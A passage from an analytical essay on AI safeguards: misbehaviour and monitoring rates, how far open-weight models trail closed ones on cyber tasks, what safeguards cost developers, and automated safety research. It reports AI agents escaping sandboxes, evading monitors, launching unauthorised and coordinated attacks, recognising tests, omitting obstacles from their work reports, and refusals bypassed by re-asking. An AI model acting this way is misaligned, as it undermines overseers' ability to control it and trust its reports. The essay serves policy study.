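The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and capability is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. In its study of cheating, AISI found no clear link with capability and concluded that how developers train a model matters a great deal, The Decoder reports. Similarly, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI traced some of the agents' behaviour to what its training had rewarded. This is encouraging, because developers can change how they train their models.

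But GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest rate in the table, recognises tests more often than its predecessor. Results also depend on the situation. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, even though it had received fewer flags in OpenAI's coding tasks.

Fewer flags can also mean that the monitor is missing more. If a monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's misbehaviour but only 45 percent of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags for the same amount of misbehaviour. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since monitors have access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning. But a developer can't assume that a drop in flags means better behaviour when the model has also become harder to monitor.

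### Lower rates, more incidents

Even a real improvement in behaviour may not reduce the number of incidents, because developers and customers keep running more agents. If $n$ is the number of runs, $r$ the share in which the model misbehaves and $d$ the share of those cases that monitors catch, then

$$\text{incidents} = nr, \qquad \text{missed incidents} = nr(1-d)$$

Suppose a developer's agents complete one million runs in a year and misbehave in 2 percent of them. If monitors catch 99 percent of these 20,000 incidents, they miss 200. The next year's model misbehaves in only 0.5 percent of runs, but there are ten million runs, so incidents rise to 50,000. If this model is also harder to monitor and the monitors catch only 95 percent, they miss 2,500. Missed incidents have risen more than twelvefold even though the misbehavior rate has fallen by three quarters.

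OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took actions that independent evaluators would consider problematic, according to The Free Press Journal, which cites Axios. The cases include escapes from sandboxes and attempts to avoid monitoring. Most caused no known harm outside the companies, and the total partly reflects how many tests the companies run.

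Serious cases seem to be much rarer. After its four incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for possible internet access. Claude found the four known incidents and no others as severe. The result depends on how well Claude can spot misbehaviour by other versions of Claude, but it suggests that a total in the tens of thousands consists mostly of minor cases.

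Counting incidents also hides how much they differ in severity. AISI warns that cheating could become more harmful even at a constant rate, since more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. Runs also aren't always independent. The formula would count the Hugging Face attack as about 700 misbehaving agents, but much of the danger came from the agents working together, which let them do things none could have done alone.

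METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. It proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

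## How long safeguards delay misuse, and what the time is worth

Suppose one developer's best model never misbehaved and nobody could jailbreak it. Other developers would still build models with the same abilities, and some would let anyone download theirs. Safeguards on the leading models can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but can't prevent it. The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts and what defenders do in the meantime.

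### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace this spread to the falling cost of training. A developer that spends $i$ dollars on training can buy $f_h(i)$ computing operations, and its algorithms turn those operations into a model with performance

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Chip makers improve $f_h$ and researchers improve $f_a$, so the same performance costs less each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same progress gives a developer a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to training data rather than computing power.

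AI chips have doubled in computing power per dollar about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost of reaching a given accuracy about every six and a half months. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell at about that rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If the cost of training language models fell at the same rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in a little over three and a half years.

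The largest developers tend to stay ahead because cheaper computing helps everyone, but they have also raised their spending faster. They are therefore likely to reach a dangerous capability first, and can use their better models to defend against the weaker ones that follow. This advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, where a model can already do everything a certain kind of attack requires and a better model may add little. The followers then catch up.

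Most attackers will never need to train a model, because they can wait for a company with a large budget to publish one. That takes months, which is a much less comfortable delay than three and a half years.

The leading developers may also be helping their competitors catch up without meaning to. After the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, researchers at Graphistry, a company that had tested it on cybersecurity work, suggested that it might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, meaning that it was trained on their outputs. Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and nobody has proved the claim. If it's true, limiting who can use the leading models would slow the developers who copy them as well as the criminals who misuse them.

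### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two things a government might want to control. The first is the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at any time. These need ever larger computing clusters, which governments can find and track. The second is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. This needs less computing every year, so a government trying to contain it would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny.

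Toner concludes that trying to contain a fixed capability indefinitely would be invasive and ineffective. But she thinks society can still prepare during an "adaptation buffer", the time between when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and when attackers can do it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They want more work on reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread.

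Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability or by forecasting it earlier. Toner favours both and thinks the usual lag between closed models and their open equivalents is valuable.

The buffer could also vanish if someone found a technique that suddenly made existing open-weight models much better at hacking, because attackers would already have the models. Toner also limits the argument to misuse and is much less confident that society could adapt to models that escape human control. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the difficulty, since most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Delaying the spread of such a model doesn't help if it does damage while only its developer has it.

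### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI calls the buffer "preparation time" and has measured how much of it the lag provides in cybersecurity. It gives open and closed models the same tasks, finds the closed model that scores closest to the open one, and counts the months between their releases. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

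Two other estimates use different tests. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared overall capability.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
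| AISI, separate cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | the best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |

The lag is longer when a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's separate tasks test one skill at a time, while its simulated network, "The Last Ones", requires a chain of 32 steps. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't even the best closed model at the time. The range of four to seven months therefore describes the best open-weight model on each kind of test. AISI gives more weight to the separate tasks because it has 70 of them and only a few simulated networks.

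All the closed models that AISI matched came out before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI doesn't predict how quickly open-weight models will repeat the jump in cyber ability that those two made in April 2026. Some early evidence came in July from Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and the leading US models. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models.

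The assessment doesn't convert this gap into months, which would depend on what counts as catching up. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, about three months after closed models first did so. But the best closed models complete it six or seven times in ten. A criminal who can make many attempts may care more about whether a model can complete the attack at all, while one who gets a single chance before the victim notices will care more about how often it succeeds.

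The open-weight models had little built-in protection against misuse. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 per task at list prices and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

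A later test by the evaluation company Vals also found a narrow gap. Vals put models in two simulated company networks and counted how many objectives they achieved. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that a version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI gives only to approved users achieved about 81 percent, while a DeepSeek model that anyone can download achieved 73 percent. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the attacker had to move from one company's systems into another's. OpenAI's model achieved 27 of the 31 objectives there, and DeepSeek's achieved 21. Two good models will score similarly on easy objectives, so the harder network is a better measure of the remaining lead.

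### Safeguards that survive a download

Open-weight models would be less of a problem if their safeguards were hard to remove. Filtering the training data is one of the most promising ways to make them so, because an attacker then has to teach the model the missing material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses before training language models. The models knew little about the dangerous topics and were no worse at other things. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text.

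Filtering pretraining data works less well for specialised biological models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested it on ESM-2, a family of models that learn patterns in protein sequences much as language models do in text. Models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting the properties of those proteins, especially ones from viruses that infect humans, but largely kept their performance on other proteins. Filtering was also more effective in larger models.

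But further training on the missing virus families undid all of this. Even for the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, the training took only about $80 of computing time. An attacker also needs the right data, so filtering offers more protection when that data is scarce or hard to assemble.

This is a serious weakness because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely release a model's parameters, as AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes. Most biological models lack even that much protection. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 95 percent of frontier language models but only 1.4 percent of other biological AI models.

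A developer can instead keep a biological tool private and publish only a description, but that protects the tool only if others can't rebuild it from the description. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes ReproBAIT, a test the institute built with SecureBio to measure how well AI agents can rebuild tools this way. AISI expects agents to get better at it as they improve at research and coding. Even a frontier language model with no dangerous biological knowledge could then weaken this protection, by doing the programming that once took a specialist team.

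### What cyber defenders did with their head start

Some developers have tried to make better use of the delay by giving defenders their strongest models first, which costs them some sales. In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos Preview to 13 large US firms, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. In November OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, to selected customers of Daybreak, a similar programme. OpenAI says Mozilla and Cisco were already using the model.

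A social media post embedded in a Mediafax article summarises a study of the 13 Glasswing firms. Chinese firms couldn't join, so the study used 267 Chinese technology firms for comparison. Relative to them, each Glasswing firm disclosed about 36 more flaws a month than expected, an increase of about 120 percent on a base of 29. The Glasswing firms' own security teams found 32 flaws a month, up from about four.

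The increase shrank to about 40 percent when the study compared the 13 with 26 large firms outside China. These firms are probably more like the Glasswing members, so the lower figure is more believable. It could still be too low, since some of the 26 may have been using other strong AI models. Freelance researchers who had been looking for flaws in the Glasswing firms' software also moved on to other companies, which is good for those companies but makes the difference between the groups look smaller. Under either comparison, early access seems to have helped defenders find flaws.

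The study counts only disclosed flaws, and finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's maker has written a fix and customers have installed it. In October 2026 so many critical flaws became public at once that people began calling it "Black October". Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that the people who respond to such emergencies were under strain. He takes this as a sign that the system is working, since more people and money are going into repairs. It may also mean that people are finding flaws faster than they can deal with them. Lambert expects the number of new flaws to take a long time to level off.

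Disclosing a flaw also starts a race, because it shows attackers where to look. An organisation is exposed if attackers can write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) before it installs the fix. Suppose the organisation takes 30 days to install a fix and attackers need 45 days to write an exploit, which leaves 15 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the organisation is exposed for 25 days per flaw. At 29 flaws a month, that adds up to 725 days of exposure, counting each flaw separately. If defenders find 65 flaws a month and the organisation installs fixes no faster, the total rises to 1,625 days. Finding more flaws is still worthwhile, since attackers might have found them anyway, but much of the benefit depends on installing fixes faster.

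Open-weight models weren't yet good at this step in the summer of 2026. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how close it gets to a full exploit. The best models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, didn't do so on any, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Until an open-weight model can match the best models on this, organisations that take weeks to install a fix have time to become faster.

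### When more effort helps the defender

AI lets both attackers and defenders put in more effort, and it isn't obvious who gains more. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who studied how the balance of attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. They found that the effect varies widely between kinds of conflict. Missiles, for example, probably favour the attacker. For software flaws, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing investment to help attackers at first and defenders later.

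A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share $p$ of them independently. Defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they have found and defenders have missed:

$$U = 100\,p(1-p)$$

If each side finds 10 percent of the program's 100 flaws, attackers have nine usable flaws. If each finds 50 percent, they have 25. But if each finds 90 percent, attackers are back to nine, and at 99 percent they have about one. Defenders eventually win because the number of flaws is limited and each fix is permanent. Early access helps defenders before then. If they have found 50 percent when attackers have found only 10 percent, five flaws are usable.

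Slow patching spoils much of this. If a typical customer has installed only 70 percent of the available fixes, the number of usable flaws on its machines is

$$U = 100\,p(1-0.7p)$$

The number of usable flaws is about nine when each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, but 33 when each finds 90 percent. Even if both sides find every flaw and the suppliers fix them all, 30 remain usable, so better AI leaves this customer worse off than at the start.

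The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because attackers and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, so attackers will more often find flaws that defenders have already fixed. It is too optimistic in another, because programmers keep writing new code with new flaws.

### Why biology needs more time

A software company can copy a fix to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine has to go through trials, manufacturing and delivery before it protects people. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took most of a year to win approval. A better model doesn't necessarily give defenders an advantage either. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

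Companies that make DNA to order can make an attack harder by checking whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. But current tools recognise a dangerous protein by its similarity to known threats, and AI could design one that resembles none of them, according to Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation*. Google DeepMind has developed a way for protein-design programs to leave a hidden mark in whatever they produce, so that screeners know to look more closely. In a test, its detectors flagged more than 99 percent of marked proteins and ignored 99.9 percent of the others. The mark doesn't protect against someone who uses a program without it, and outside experts warn that AI could also remove it.

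Biological defenders are getting early access too. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra but looser limits on what it answers. In a test of risky biological knowledge, it refused 9.4 percent of the questions, while Astra refused 29.2 percent. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that only approved organisations can use it, with a separate route for government work on biodefence and health emergencies. The UK has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

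These programmes may speed up research, but they do less to shorten trials, manufacturing and delivery. Governments can start earliest on defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Toner lists protective equipment, disease monitoring, antivirals that work against many viruses, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine.

### Comparing the delay with the need

Let $L$ be the number of months between a closed model gaining a dangerous capability and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders need $T$ months to prepare, and they start $s$ months after the closed model appears. The time during which attackers have the capability and the defence isn't ready is

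$$E = \max(0,\ s + T - L)$$

If safeguards delay misuse by five months, a software company that starts at once and needs three months to find and fix its flaws will finish with two months to spare. If it starts three months late, it will be exposed for a month.

Late starts are easy to imagine. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On December 1, AISI reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The network, Zero Energy, has much stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

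The models had some help, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was there to respond, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. If open-weight models trail Astra by the same four to seven months, they will match it between January and April 2027. An organisation that waited for the December announcement had already lost about three of those months. OpenAI had given an earlier warning when it put Astra's cyber abilities in its highest risk category.

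If a biological defence takes two years to complete and work starts immediately, a five-month delay leaves people exposed for 19 months. At a 1 percent chance of a successful attack each month, the total risk is about 17 percent. Safeguards that doubled the delay to ten months would cut the exposure to 14 months and the risk to about 13 percent. Eliminating the exposure would take a two-year delay or, with the five-month delay, starting work 19 months before the closed model exists. In practice, the defence may give some protection before it is complete, so the risk may fall gradually. Toner thinks the buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens began in early 2025, when OpenAI wrote in the safety report on its Deep Research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. A government that started a two-year programme then would be nearly finished by the end of 2026.

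Defenders also rarely face one capability at a time. Suppose a new one appears every two months, and the same team has five months to deal with each but needs only three. The team finishes the first job two months early, the second a month early, and the third just in time. The fourth is a month late, and each one after that is a month later than the one before, even though the team has five months for each three-month job.

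## What safeguards cost the developer

Safeguards gain time, but they require extra computers and block some harmless requests by mistake. Developers also hold back features or whole models that they could have sold, and staff who work on safeguards have less time to build the next model. These losses make up the safety tax, which is whatever a developer gives up in compute, speed, usefulness or sales to make a system safer.

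Developers have published some figures on how much computing their safeguards use and on mistaken refusals. The sales lost to delays and withheld features are harder to estimate, because nobody knows what customers would have bought.

### Anthropic's falling tax

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what to allow and block. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes many examples of allowed and blocked content, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. If a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples.

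*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a version of its safeguard with two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway. Together they raised the share of test jailbreaks that the system refused from 14 percent to over 95 percent. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of real users' requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype had refused far more requests because the team had prioritized robustness.

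A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computing cost in stages:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
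| Probe first, better classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading the request and answer together worked better but cost half as much again. The next design saved money by sending only suspicious conversations to the expensive classifier. If that classifier costs $c$ per conversation, the cheap one costs about $c/3$ and passes on about 10 percent of conversations. The average cost is then

$$\frac{c}{3} + 0.10c \approx 0.43c$$

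The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to internal activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Because the probe adds almost no compute and passes on about 5.5 percent of conversations, the average compute is about $0.055c$, roughly an eighth of the previous figure. This design used the least compute and was also the hardest to break in Anthropic's own tests, though it refused slightly more requests than the two before it.

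Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that since 2025, the extra computing needed for classifiers has fallen from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent, and refusals of harmless requests have fallen by 87 percent. The 1 percent figure is for conversations with Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. The same classifiers would add about 5 percent to the cost of a model that cost one-fifth as much to run.

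The 87 percent drop is from the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points to the 0.05 percent in the table's last row. The table gives only 0.073 percent for the older design, so most of the drop seems to have come from something other than the new architecture, such as better training or a different mix of requests. The 0.05 percent also counts every refused request, including any that were harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals may be lower.

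Refusals have to be this rare because dangerous users are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from someone trying to build a weapon. A system that refuses one request in 2,000 will refuse 50, and at least 49 of those will be harmless. These mistakes are unlikely to affect everyone equally, since the probe was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific questions. If one request in 100 concerned chemistry or biology, and all the refusals fell on those requests, the system would refuse 5 percent of scientists' requests in those fields.

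Reducing the computing overhead of classifiers can save a developer a lot of money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If serving customers accounted for $4 billion of that before any classifiers, a 23.7 percent overhead would add about $950 million, and a 1 percent overhead would add $40 million.

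### OpenAI's rising tax

GPT-6 Astra shows how a new capability can increase the burden of safeguards on a developer. On September 1, 2026, it became the first OpenAI model to be rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for classifying dangerous capabilities. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

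OpenAI had begun adding protections in August, when it could not yet rule out this rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. As in Anthropic's design, detectors that use little computing check every token and pass anything suspicious to systems that use more. But OpenAI's monitoring is harder than screening for weapons questions, because it has to follow an agent's actions and reasoning through a whole task to detect break-ins, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards.

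The 20 percent applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors. If that were half of the company's total computing, monitoring would add about 10 percent to the total. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring from training and tests to all of Astra's tool use inside the company and to customers' tool use.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's engineers also had to isolate its research environments more strictly, and many research jobs had to wait until they met the new standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so some capability research waited longer. It says the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total.

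OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks. The cost of such a delay depends on whether customers wait. If a new model would bring in an extra $200 million a month, a six-week delay costs $300 million in sales, and more if some customers sign long contracts with a competitor in the meantime.

When OpenAI released Astra, it gave only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber functions. It was holding back functions it wanted to sell, since it sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Even the ordinary version went to vetted organisations first. TechRadar reports that the staggered release frustrated users and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised.

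OpenAI warned that even for customers who got the model, safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor for misbehaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a business is using the model through its own software, the task stops.

The usefulness lost to safeguards then rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. This model is much better than GPT-6 Astra at exploiting flaws. In an internal OpenAI test on recent flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, it ran code of its own choosing in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI also tightened the default limits, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company admits the new model is less useful than its predecessor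 for cybersecurity work that OpenAI's rules allow. Customers wouldn't have seen this loss in the price, which fell by 20 percent.

### Why cyber safeguards cost more

These cases differ partly because the companies were solving different problems. Anthropic spent a year making one kind of screening cheaper, while OpenAI was building protections for a new level of capability. OpenAI's monitoring may also get cheaper with practice.

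Engineers can do less about the overlap between harmful and harmless requests. A classifier in effect scores each request by how harmful it looks and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attackers but also blocks more innocent users. This trade-off is mild for requests with few innocent uses, such as how to make a nerve agent. It is worse in cybersecurity, where a hospital's security team and a criminal gang may both ask for a working attack on the hospital's software. If their requests are identical, no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone.

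Developers therefore check who is asking. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has one tier for defenders, Daybreak Blue, and another, Daybreak Red, for work such as staging test attacks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). By default, Daybreak Red customers can use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API only from approved networks. Google gave vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon first, and Anthropic now has three tiers of access.

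Access tiers let a developer sell some capabilities it would otherwise withhold, but it has to vet customers and will exclude some people who would have used the model well. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The part of the safety tax that falls on these researchers won't appear in OpenAI's accounts.

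### When safety work pays for itself

Safety work uses computers, engineers and time that could otherwise go to capability work. A chip running a monitor can't train a model at the same time. But some safety work also improves the product. Training a model on human raters' scores, for instance, teaches it both to refuse dangerous requests and to give more useful answers to ordinary ones.

Businesses also want agents that do what they were told and nothing else. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Both are safety problems that customers would also complain about.

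GPT-6 Cyber is a more successful example. OpenAI gave it hard tasks in an environment full of easy targets that it had no permission to attack. Without safety instructions, it attacked one of them in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for the previous cyber model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber is better than GPT-6 Astra at most cyber tasks. Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. Either way, learning to stay within bounds doesn't seem to have made it much less capable.

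But customers reward only the reliability they can see. According to Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra's reports on its work more often leave out obstacles it ran into. A customer who doesn't check may even prefer a report that omits them. Customers also gain little from safeguards against biological weapons or from monitors on a developer's internal tests, so the developer needs another reason to pay for those.

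One such reason is that a developer may need safeguards to sell the model at all. Sharma and colleagues developed their classifiers so that Anthropic could widely release models with advanced scientific abilities. If a company won't release a model without safeguards, it has to pay for them to earn anything from the model. A model that brings in $100 for every $50 spent on computing is still profitable when classifiers raise that spending to $62.

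Safeguards can be expensive and can make a model less helpful. OpenAI's monitoring has a large computing bill, and GPT-6.2 Astra gives less help with permitted work. But safeguards don't always reduce performance. Anthropic's newer classifiers screen conversations for a small fraction of the old cost, and they leave the answers to more than 99.9 percent of requests unchanged.

To measure how much safeguards reduce a model's usefulness, a developer would have to compare two versions of the same model that differ only in their safeguards. This is easy for a classifier, which engineers can switch off, but for safety training it would mean training the model twice, at great expense. Developers often compare successive models instead, which can't isolate the effect of the safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless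 ones, but Astra is a more capable model, and it might have been more useful still without the safety training.

### How much developers spend

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It is hard to tell how close any developer comes, because safety spending has no agreed definition.

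Suppose a developer with a $10 billion research budget spends $500 million on alignment research, $1 billion on security, and $2 billion on training that makes its models both more helpful and better behaved. Its safety share is 5 percent if only alignment research counts, 15 percent with security, and 35 percent with the training as well. The company could claim to have met a safety spending target by counting more of its existing work as safety. Staff numbers are no easier to interpret, since an engineer who makes agents more reliable could be counted under either safety or capabilities.

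The published figures are incomplete. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative to support people who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI also spent $1.2 million on a search that produced patches for 948 potential flaws in the Linux kernel, or about $1,270 for each. It says it devotes a "significant amount" of its frontier compute to this kind of work free of charge, but it doesn't give a figure. All of this helps society's defences rather than making OpenAI's own models safer, so it might not count towards the third.

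Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing gives investors a computing total but not the share that went to safety. It also says that security concerns delayed the training of a powerful new model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company. A developer addressing regulators has the opposite incentive, to make its safety spending look as large as possible. Without a common definition of safety spending and an outside audit, investors and regulators can't reliably tell from these statements how much developers spend on it.

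## Whether automated research helps safety as much as capability

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of safety's share of its computing, a figure missing from its prospectus. During one week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Safety's share was about 12 percent within the research that AI systems drove. AI systems are doing more AI research every month. If they speed up capability research more than safety research, capability will advance faster than safety even if no developer changes its budget.

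The size of the effect depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Suppose AI systems do a share $p$ of a research process $s$ times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at the old speed. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies this rule to the work of AI companies. If AI does 90 percent of capability research ten times as fast, capability research speeds up 5.3-fold. If it can do only 60 percent of safety research at that speed, safety research speeds up 2.2-fold.

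Suppose that before automation, the unprotected hazard in Gan's law doubled once a year and safety research halved it once a year, so the danger stayed constant. After automation, the hazard would double 5.3 times a year and safety research would halve it 2.2 times, so the danger would be about 8.5 times as high after one year. If AI could do 90 percent of safety research too, the danger would stay constant, though the doubling and halving would both happen faster than before automation.

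### Why capability may gain more

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) identifies measurement as one obstacle for safety research. An AI system trying to make a model better at mathematics gets a score after each attempt and can keep whatever works. If it is trying to make a model more honest, a better score is ambiguous, because the model may have stopped deceiving people or may have become better at hiding the deception.

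*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if the AIs doing it never try to undermine it. The research includes important "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. One example might be judging whether 50 experiments, taken together, show that a model is safe to release. If the AIs and the people checking their work miss the same error, they will be confident in a model that isn't aligned. This is worse than failing to find a solution, because people who know they have failed can hold the model back.

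### Why safety may keep up

But a lot of safety work is ordinary engineering, such as building sandboxes, training classifiers and writing monitoring software, and a model that is good at programming can help with all of it. Chan and colleagues add that AI researchers may be easier to oversee than human ones in some respects, because they leave detailed logs and a company can watch everything they do, which human employees wouldn't accept. Automating routine work could also give people more time for oversight, unless the company uses that time to advance capabilities.

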